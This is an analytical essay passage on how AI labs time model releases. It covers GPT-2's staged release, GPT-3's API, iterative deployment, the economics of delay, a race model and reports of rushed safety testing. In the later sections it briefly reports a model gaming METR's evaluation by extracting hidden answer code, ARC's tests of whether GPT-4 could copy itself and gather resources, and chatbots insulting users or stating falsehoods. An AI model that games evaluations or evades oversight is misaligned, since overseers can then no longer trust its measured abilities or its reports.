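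Withholding the weights also made it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's results and prepare defences. Zellers thought that not releasing the model was the biggest danger, because researchers who had never studied it would not know how to respond when an adversary built a better one. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that large models were the best tools for recognising their own text, so OpenAI was slowing down countermeasures more than copies. Howard was concerned about who could afford to replicate GPT-2, because a foreign government could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign, while many of the people who would have to resist it could not spend that much.

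The fullest defence came from Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. When somebody flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the comments were detectable because nearly all of them followed the same formats. With GPT-2, the same person could have generated any number of short comments in different words. The model's incoherence in longer texts would hardly have mattered.

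Zelikman accepted that someone would probably copy GPT-2 within months, and that large companies and governments could do it most easily. He still thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers some chance to respond and let researchers practise on a case where the stakes were fairly low. Howard drew on computer security, where people who find a flaw are expected to warn others before publishing the details. He did not want AI researchers to get used to skipping the warning. But he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" when asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

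The argument that holding back GPT-2 was practice for later models also changed Leahy's mind. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding the model out of corporate greed. A call with OpenAI's staff about disinformation did not convince him otherwise. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher was worried about much more powerful systems and thought their developers should be able to take their time without being ridiculed. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break such a norm.

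By August the two camps agreed on much of the evidence. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned the publicity. The strongest part of OpenAI's case therefore concerned future models, the next of which was GPT-3.

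### A company that needed billions

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI created a profit-making arm. OpenAI had started as a non-profit in 2015 but now expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward". OpenAI wrote that for the time being it would focus on research rather than commercial products.

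On 22 July, Microsoft (2019) announced that it was investing $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two companies would build a computing platform together. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

Some outsiders had never trusted OpenAI's public-spirited aims. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, called the organisation a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project" in an interview for *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, answered that the company could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. It is harder for a company to refuse a licence when it depends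 on the money. Microsoft had also become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so part of its investment could come back to it as payment for computing.

### GPT-3 goes on sale

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computing to train. A user could get it to do a new task by describing the task and giving a few examples in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations. GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, correct grammar, and write news articles that readers generally could not tell from ones written by people.

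The researchers tried not to attract attention. They delayed the paper by some months, and a senior employee told Shevlane that they deliberately made it "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and discussion of the model's weaknesses. OpenAI did not publish a blog post about it.

About two weeks later, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3. According to the same employee, the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more of its staff played with them. People soon thought it might be good enough to sell. The employee mentioned "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and added that showing it could make money helped OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

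Customers had to apply for a private beta, a trial with a limited number of users. Developers had to pass a review before a GPT-3 application could go live. OpenAI (2020) asked who would use the application, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI considered a service risky if people could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a person in charge of the output, limiting its length or filtering it. OpenAI would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, astroturfing or deliberate deception.

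OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. First, the income would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, such large models were so expensive to run that only bigger companies could use them, whereas an API would also serve small businesses. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. It thought starting with few users and admitting more over time was safer than publishing weights that it could not take back.

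The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API, but it does little to justify withholding the weights. If OpenAI had also released the weights, cloud companies could have hosted the model for small businesses, as hosting companies did with Meta's Llama models a few years later. They would also have competed with OpenAI on price. The case for withholding the weights therefore has to rest on earning income and controlling misuse.

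In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services, but did not publish the price. OpenAI (2020) wrote that API customers could continue as before and that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

The researchers' attempt to keep GPT-3 quiet failed once the product launched, because a company can hardly find customers for a model while hiding what it can do. In July, early customers began posting their results online, and by Shevlane's count, tweets mentioning the model peaked at about 900 every three hours. The most popular ones showed it writing working software. After the Microsoft deal, someone posted *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?* on a forum, asking whether news of commercial success would encourage competitors to invest more in large models.

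### Was safety a cover for commerce?

For GPT-2, the record mostly contradicts the charge that OpenAI invented a danger to protect a business. In 2018, before OpenAI had a profit-making arm, its staff helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, and the company predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. People inside the company also told a colleague not to release GPT-2 before the US midterm elections that November. The strongest evidence that OpenAI wasn't saving GPT-2 for paying customers is that it gave the full model away more than three months after Microsoft invested, and the licence on its GPT-2 code allowed anyone to sell copies.

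Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Attention helps a laboratory hire and raise money whatever its intentions, and the GPT-2 announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that the decision was also partly symbolic, a way to start changing publication habits before the change became urgent. They had noticed in January that Google was working on similar text generation, and they wanted to shape the discussion before anyone else did. Their accounts are consistent with concern about safety, but the staff were defending their own decision, in interviews at least several months later.

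The commercial explanation is much stronger for GPT-3. OpenAI launched its API less than eleven months after writing that a product would change its focus, and it listed income first among its reasons. It had published the full GPT-2 model after watching for misuse for nine months, but about two years after it trained GPT-3, the public still could not download that model. The Microsoft licence is especially hard to explain by safety, because it brought in a second company that would build products on GPT-3. OpenAI may have trusted Microsoft to be careful, but that would only have made the deal acceptable, and OpenAI made it for the money and the partnership.

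Some of OpenAI's actions in 2020 do not fit a purely commercial motive. Tens of thousands of people were asking for access to GPT-3, but OpenAI made them wait while it reviewed each application, which must have reduced its sales. The researchers also delayed their paper and tried to make it boring, whereas a company that wanted only revenue would have advertised GPT-3 from the first day. The research and product teams wanted different things, so no single motive explains everything OpenAI did that year.

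One design could satisfy both teams because charging for a model and policing its use require almost the same tools. The developer has to keep people from downloading the model, since both paying customers and banned users could switch to a free copy. It has to identify each customer to send a bill or close an account. It counts and logs the text that passes through, which lets it charge for usage and look for spam. To curb misuse, OpenAI also limited how fast customers could send requests, and these limits helped customers control their spending.

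GPT-2 was cheap enough for students to copy with some free computing. GPT-3 was so large that the cost of training it kept would-be copiers away for much longer, and Shevlane argues that this gave OpenAI the bottleneck it needed to impose any rules. He leaves open whether the company planned this as a safety measure or mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

This overlap limits what anyone can infer from the choice of an API. Under Commey's formula, if hosted access is more profitable and less harmful than publishing the weights, a laboratory will choose it however little it cares about harm. Income alone would probably have led OpenAI to sell GPT-3 through an API. Its concern about misuse shows more clearly in the conditions it attached, such as the reviews and the slow admission of customers, because those cost it money.

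Critics who feared advanced AI saw a danger in GPT-3 that reviewing customers could not address. Leahy, who had become a full-time researcher on such models, believed that OpenAI had shown everyone how much a laboratory could gain just by making its models bigger. He called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". In late 2020 a group of safety researchers left OpenAI to found their own organisation. Many onlookers assumed that they objected to the company's commercial direction, usually citing the API, but the researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI when Shevlane wrote, so their departure is only weak evidence of such an objection.

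### The case for learning from release

OpenAI later developed a general argument for releasing models early and often, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It argues that nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so a developer should release it while it is still fairly weak, watch what happens and improve the safeguards before releasing the next one. This also gives the public and governments time to adjust. Hosted access suits this policy better than downloads do, because OpenAI could check the text itself with the API, whereas with GPT-2 it had to look for signs of misuse from the outside.

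OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best early evidence for the argument. The company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, many in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to promote dubious medical products in spam and to act out racist fantasies.

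OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk. Zelikman had expressed a similar worry in 2019.

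OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less thoroughly than it might have for a product. It was slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. By March 2022 it was confident enough in its ability to catch abuse to end the waiting list for the API.

OpenAI found that safety work could pay for itself. Its researchers had trained the InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of their work on long-term safety, and customers overwhelmingly preferred these models to the original GPT-3. The company acknowledged that safety and profit would sometimes conflict. It may have to delay a profitable launch to test a stronger model properly, and a customer may be happy with automated marketing copy that makes the internet worse for everyone else.

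These lessons are more believable because they are specific and some are unflattering. But OpenAI did not publish how many cases of each kind it had found or how many it might have missed, and it was judging a policy that earned it money. Its findings show that it learned things from customers that it had not learned in the laboratory, but not that it needed so many customers to do so. A longer private trial might have taught it most of the same lessons with less risk, though it would have brought in less income.

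OpenAI has since changed its mind about GPT-2. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first decision to withhold the model as an example of "outsized caution". OpenAI says it used to expect a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, but now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and can learn from each how to make the next one safe. As Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the document called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

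Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history and argued that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The events of 2019 support him, at least from May onwards, since OpenAI released larger versions step by step and published what it had learned each time. The lack of known misuse does not prove that the caution was excessive, because OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how people would use the model. The disagreement matters for later models because a company that sees GPT-2 as a false alarm may demand stronger evidence of danger before it delays a launch.

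The main objection to iterative deployment is that experience with harmless models may teach developers little about dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* contrasts global warming, which does more damage with each rise in temperature, with AI, which on this view is not dangerous until some specific point. GPT-3, it argues, hurt nobody. If that is right, a developer could complete many successful releases and still be unprepared for the one that matters. Spam filters tested on GPT-3's customers would help little against a model that deliberately hid what it was doing. Gradual release prepares developers only to the extent that one model's failures resemble the next's. Each release may also push competitors to move faster, leaving everyone less time to learn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* accepts that the downsides of continuous deployment could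 come to outweigh the benefits, and names "accelerating an unsafe race" as one possible reason.

A case from 2026 partly supports both sides. OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, and the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But the users worked for OpenAI, so the company learned about the failures without having sold the model to anyone.

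## What a delay costs and how rivals' launches set release dates

Testing a model privately for another three months reduces a developer's income as well as delaying it, because prices fall in the meantime and a rival may launch first.

### The price of three months

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. If a model's income falls at the same rate, a model that earns 100 in its first month earns 81 in its second, 65 in its third and less than 10 in its twelfth. It earns 480 over the year, including 246 in the first three months. If the developer launches three months late and still retires the model on the planned date, it loses that 246, or 51% of the total.

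The same calculation works for other rates. If income falls by a factor of F over a year, and the developer had planned to sell the model for twelve months, a delay of d months costs this share of the total:

L = (1 − F^(−d/12)) / (1 − 1/F)

| Fall in income over a year | One month late | Three months late | Six months late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 5-fold | 16% | 41% | 69% |
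| 13-fold | 21% | 51% | 78% |
| 75-fold | 31% | 67% | 90% |

The 5-fold row uses the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*. The 75-fold row uses Roodman and Bye's rate for newly reached scores. That rate slows later, so the row overstates the loss over a full year.

Customers usually buy more as prices fall, but the example assumes that they buy the same amount every month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar effect in early 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He estimated that the cost of producing a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, yet companies were spending about ten times more each year because they wanted both more of that ability and smarter models.

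Growth in volume can lower or raise the cost of a delay. Suppose volume grows by 10% a month across the whole market, whether or not this model is on sale. A model launched three months late misses the highest prices but is on sale when there are the most customers, so the delay costs 39% instead of 51%. If growth starts only at launch, because customers need time to build the model into their software, the delay costs 54%.

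Profit may also fall faster than price. If a model launches at $40 per million tokens, its computing cost stays at $5, and prices fall 19% a month, the developer would start losing money on each token after about ten months. A three-month delay would cost it 63% of the profit it could have made before then. If computing costs fell as fast as prices, the delay would again cost it 51%.

Moving the retirement date matters much less. A developer that launches three months late and also retires the model three months late still loses 47%, because the extra months at the end bring in little.

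A model may be its maker's newest main model for far less than a year. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.1 on 12 November, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. GPT-5 was therefore the company's newest main model for 97 days, and GPT-5.1 for 29. A three-month delay would have taken up nearly all of GPT-5's time in that position and more than all of GPT-5.1's.

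The weakest assumption is that a developer's own prices follow the 13-fold trend. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch's study tracks the cost of reaching a set performance level, not average prices. A developer with no close rival can cut its prices slowly. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $30 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, that November, a fall of about 8% a month.

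Such a lead rarely lasts. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models or the services around them. So the loss from a delay depends heavily on what competitors are doing. A developer far ahead of them might lose little by waiting a month, while one expecting a rival's launch next week could lose most of the premium it hoped to charge.

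### What a developer can get for waiting

Developers can also use the months before a launch to improve the product. Testers find faults, engineers make the model cheaper to run, and training on human feedback makes its answers more useful. A developer that spends three months this way may recover part of the lost income through higher sales.

Delaying a release can also reduce harm to others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for cybersecurity, where the same language model can help people repair software or attack it. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or work backwards from the patch. If both sides get the new model on the same day, the attacker still has the advantage of fewer steps.

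In Landolt and colleagues' model, a laboratory chooses how long defenders have access to a new system before its public launch. Its payoff is the benefit to defenders minus the income it loses by delaying that launch. They found that a period of early access was best for both defenders and the laboratory. An immediate public launch gave the new system to attackers and defenders at the same time, while an embargo left both with the older one.

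The result depends on the laboratory counting the defenders' benefit as its own. A company that cared only about income would skip the early-access period unless customers, insurers or governments rewarded it. The figures for how much each model helps attackers and defenders are rough, because they came from a panel of language models. The game also has only one laboratory, while a real laboratory has to consider whether a competitor will release a similar model to everybody during its own early-access period for defenders.

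### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution in a race to build the first very powerful AI. It is not about chatbots. In the model, each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

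The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams have no further reason to change when the gain equals the cost:

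s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety.

More rivals therefore mean less caution. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Each team in the larger race has less to lose by taking a risk, because it probably would not have won anyway. When enmity falls to e = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster with five teams drops to 60%.

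Close rivals have a similar effect when everyone's ability is public. Let Δ be the gap in ability between the leader and the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if letting the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, is at least as good. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.1.

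The paper's least expected result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know more. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when nobody knows anything to 67% when everyone knows everything. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

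### How well the race model fits text products

The model fits some features of the market well. Companies can often see how close their rivals are, because rivals publish benchmark scores and anyone can try their products. Each company also loses something when a rival succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues add that teams may reach a dangerous level of risk gradually, as each lowers its precautions a little in response to the others.

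Other features of the model fit the market badly. The model has a single race with one prize, whereas several companies sell text at the same time and a late one can still find customers. Companies also launch again a few months later, so losing one round does not end their chances. The model counts only the winner's precautions, but in a market any carelessly released product can hurt people, whether or not it launched first.

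Most failures of text products are also smaller than the disaster in the model, and a developer that hosts its product can correct some of them within days. The developer therefore has a reason to launch early and fix problems later, although a bad failure can drive customers away, which is a reason to wait.

Caution does not always slow down a text product. Where safety work makes a model more useful, as it did with InstructGPT, a company will do some of it for commercial reasons. Safety and commercial interests conflict more over tests that take weeks and that customers never notice.

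The race model may be too optimistic in one respect. Its teams cut their precautions even though a disaster would ruin them all equally, which gives each a selfish reason to avoid one. But when a chatbot helps someone flood a website with fake reviews, the developer may bear almost none of the harm, which would put χ in Commey's formula close to zero.

### Google holds back LaMDA

In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced LaMDA, a model trained for conversation, but did not offer the public a chatbot based on it. From August 2022, people could apply to try a few narrow demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Two of the researchers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had failed to persuade Google to release a chatbot and left in 2021 to found Character.AI, which offered one.

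Google's managers said they were cautious partly to protect the company's reputation. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because people expected true answers from it. Google's language model LaMDA, like other models of the time, made things up.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its search business brought in about $162 billion in 2022, mostly from ads shown next to lists of links. A chatbot that answered questions directly would leave less room for ads. It would also cost more to run. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, estimated in early 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

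Every month without a chatbot cost Google whatever the chatbot would have earned, but it also protected Google's income from search. As long as no competitor offered a good chatbot, waiting may have been the more profitable choice. Google's concern about false answers was also a reason to wait. The delay in releasing LaMDA is therefore weak evidence that the company would give up money for safety.

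### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic is a better test because it had no older product to protect. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but delayed the release by "roughly six months", Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, because it was not sure how safe the new technology was and did not want to start a race. He acknowledged that Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success, and said the choice "had real commercial consequences".

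Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. The timing partly supports him, since a company with no product and large computing bills would normally want to start selling. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version in spring 2022, and the public launch came on 14 March 2023. The whole gap was longer than six months, and some of it may have gone into ordinary product work.

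In the same account, Anthropic said it began offering Claude because the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed. Other companies' launches had removed one of its reasons for waiting. If a similar chatbot is already on sale, releasing another does less to speed up the race, while staying out of the market still costs money.

Anthropic gave up the first launch, but the delay does not seem to have ruined its prospects. By late 2026 its revenue appeared to be higher than OpenAI's. Nobody can tell how much Anthropic would have earned if it had launched in 2022, but its later success does not fit a model in which the first company to launch wins the only prize.

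### Two weeks to ChatGPT

OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 and had considered releasing a chatbot along with it. Employees later told reporters that in mid-November 2022 managers decided to release a chatbot based on an older model first, partly because they feared that another company would release one before GPT-4 was ready. OpenAI launched the chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and did little to advertise it. Customers were already using the GPT-3.5 family of models behind it, so the company probably thought it was adding a new interface but little new risk. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

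If the employees were right about the motive, Anthropic's restraint did little to prevent a race. While Anthropic kept Claude off the market, it could not make competitors confident that it would continue to do so. The race model's result about information may apply here. A laboratory that knows a rival has a chatbot, but not when it will launch, has a reason to hurry even if the rival intends to wait.

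Fear of a rival explains OpenAI's two-week rush better than it explains the decision to launch. The company also wanted to learn how the public would use a chatbot before it released GPT-4, and its policy of learning from early releases would have favoured a launch that winter anyway. The accounts of its motive also come from people recalling a single decision.

### Google and Microsoft follow in February

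Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search, according to Fortune (2025). On 6 February 2023, 68 days after the launch, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA.

The following day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on an OpenAI model. Microsoft had a small share of the search market and little advertising income to lose. It estimated that each additional percentage point of the market would add $2 billion a year in revenue. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

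Both companies had problems almost immediately. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, though investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's challenge as much as to the mistake. In long conversations, Bing's chatbot insulted users and professed love to a journalist. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

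Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Staff who had tested it internally later told reporters that some of them had asked the company not to launch it, and that one had called it "a pathological liar". They also said that the head of Google's responsible-innovation team had changed a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added risks to the list and sent it to senior managers, who had decided on a limited, experimental launch.

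Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival's launch setting a release date. Google had kept LaMDA from the public for a year and a half, then announced a product based on it within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. The technology still made things up, though Google reduced the risk somewhat by starting with selected testers. The main change was commercial, because ChatGPT had started to threaten the search income that Google had protected by waiting.

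These failures also fit poorly with the race model's single disaster. Microsoft could limit conversations within ten days because it hosted the model, and Bing attracted much attention despite its insults. But Alphabet's investors punished the company for a small factual error in an advertisement. These results give companies no simple reason to hurry or to wait. A newcomer with little to lose may accept embarrassment that would be very expensive for an established company.

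### What the forecasters expected of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it considered how its launches would affect other companies. Its system card for the model defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. Concern about this risk was one reason OpenAI worked on safety before the launch.

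Readers who quoted the card at launch found the length of that work given as "eight months", while a later copy has "six months". The later copy also states that OpenAI had been revising the model and its launch plan since early August 2022, a little over seven months before the official release. Microsoft then confirmed that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so members of the public had begun using a version of it in February, about six months after August.

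To study acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect concrete signs of a faster race. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and that quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received would too.

OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting another six months. It offered the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers on the day of the announcement, opened a waiting list for the API, gave a live demonstration and named companies already building products on it. The system card partly explains why OpenAI did not rely on quiet publicity. Recent launches had taught the company that this has a limited effect when a new ability is easy to try. ChatGPT is the obvious example, since it had become famous with almost no advertising.

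The card gives no reason for rejecting the longer delay. It also omits the forecasts' numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a large or tiny effect. OpenAI called its approach to such forecasts experimental. The exercise shows that the company knew a delay might slow the race, but not that it ignored a strong warning.

Delaying GPT-4 by another six months would have been expensive. In the example where the price falls 13-fold a year, a six-month delay costs 78% of a year's income. GPT-4 had few close competitors and its price fell more slowly, so the loss might have been nearer the 50% in the table's first row. The delay would also have given Anthropic and Google half a year to win customers, since Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4 and Google opened Bard a week later.

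It is also unclear how much OpenAI could still have delayed the release by then. Even if OpenAI had withheld GPT-4 from its own customers, competitors would have seen what the model could do as long as Microsoft kept it in Bing. A real delay would have required Microsoft to remove the model from a product it had just announced. The best time to act on the forecasters' advice was before February, but the card does not give the date of the exercise.

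The earlier months of work had brought commercial benefits as well as safety. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. People comparing answers to real users' prompts preferred GPT-4's to those of the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT about 61% of the time. Another six months would have brought more improvements, but probably smaller ones, while the cost of each additional month would have stayed high.

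The card mentions another way to slow a race. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it and help it. In the race model, that promise would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But it applies only to a competitor that is close to building such a system, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and not to one that just has a better chatbot.

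### Reports of shortened testing

A developer that cannot move its launch date may cut the time for tests. In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees later complained that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the date, according to a Washington Post report recounted in Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. One employee, quoted in the title, said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

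OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes a longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers tried to make the model misbehave, beginning with early versions. The two accounts are compatible because the outside testing started in March, whereas the employees were complaining about the formal tests for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI ran shortly before the launch. Early testing reveals many problems, but it cannot show how the finished model behaves.

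A similar dispute arose over o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that many employees thought the model was not ready, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed to launch it to strengthen OpenAI's reputation as a leader in AI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was often caught between research teams and commercial teams that wanted to release products. The commercial benefit in this case came from appearing to be ahead of competitors, which a company can value even before a model earns much.

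In April 2025, someone familiar with the testing of o3, a successor to o1, complained that OpenAI had tested its models more thoroughly when they were less important. Windows Central repeats the person's explanation: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Some testers were expected to have less than a week. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

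OpenAI's answer is plausible for some tests. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and engineers can reuse the tests they built for the previous model. Comparing the months spent testing GPT-4 with the days spent testing o3 therefore exaggerates the loss of care. But testers still need time to read what a model did, look for unexpected faults and repeat the tests after the developer fixes something. A deadline of a few days leaves little time to change the launch after a bad result.

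Google may also have brought forward the next disputed release date, that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In November 2025, Google announced Gemini 3 and released it to its enormous audience the same day. Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2025), Altman declared OpenAI's own "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 the following week, earlier than expected, as its first response to Gemini.

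OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told journalists that the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Fortune, 2025). The company had been working on the model for many months. Both accounts may be largely true, because OpenAI could have built the model long before Gemini 3 appeared and still brought the launch forward by a week or two. In the 13-fold example, two weeks are worth about 11% of a year's income. An earlier date leaves OpenAI less time to deal with any problem its tests find, but it does not prove that the company shortened those tests.

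By mid-2026, governments were also affecting release dates. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 for security reasons and to let the government approve access customer by customer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards that would guide how fast the company developed its models.

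Outside testers had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to GPT-4 in 2023. Before GPT-4's launch, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. It received early versions but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave the research group METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning.

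But better access did not produce a clear result. METR wanted to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measurement therefore depended heavily on which attempts METR recognised as cheating and how it counted them. Problems like this take people time to sort out. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, so readers cannot be sure that METR could publish everything it thought important.

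David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, an average of one every three and a half months. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

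Robinson objected mainly to iterative deployment itself. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Longer testing before each launch would only partly address this, because a company that relies on finding problems after release will still find some too late.

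Robinson's account deserves more weight than the anonymous complaints about GPT-4o and o3 because he gave his name and had seen many launches from the inside. It is still one person's judgement, and he did not publish a list of skipped tests. Almost all the detailed reports of shortened testing concern OpenAI, which may mean that it hurried more than its competitors, or only that more of its employees talked to journalists.

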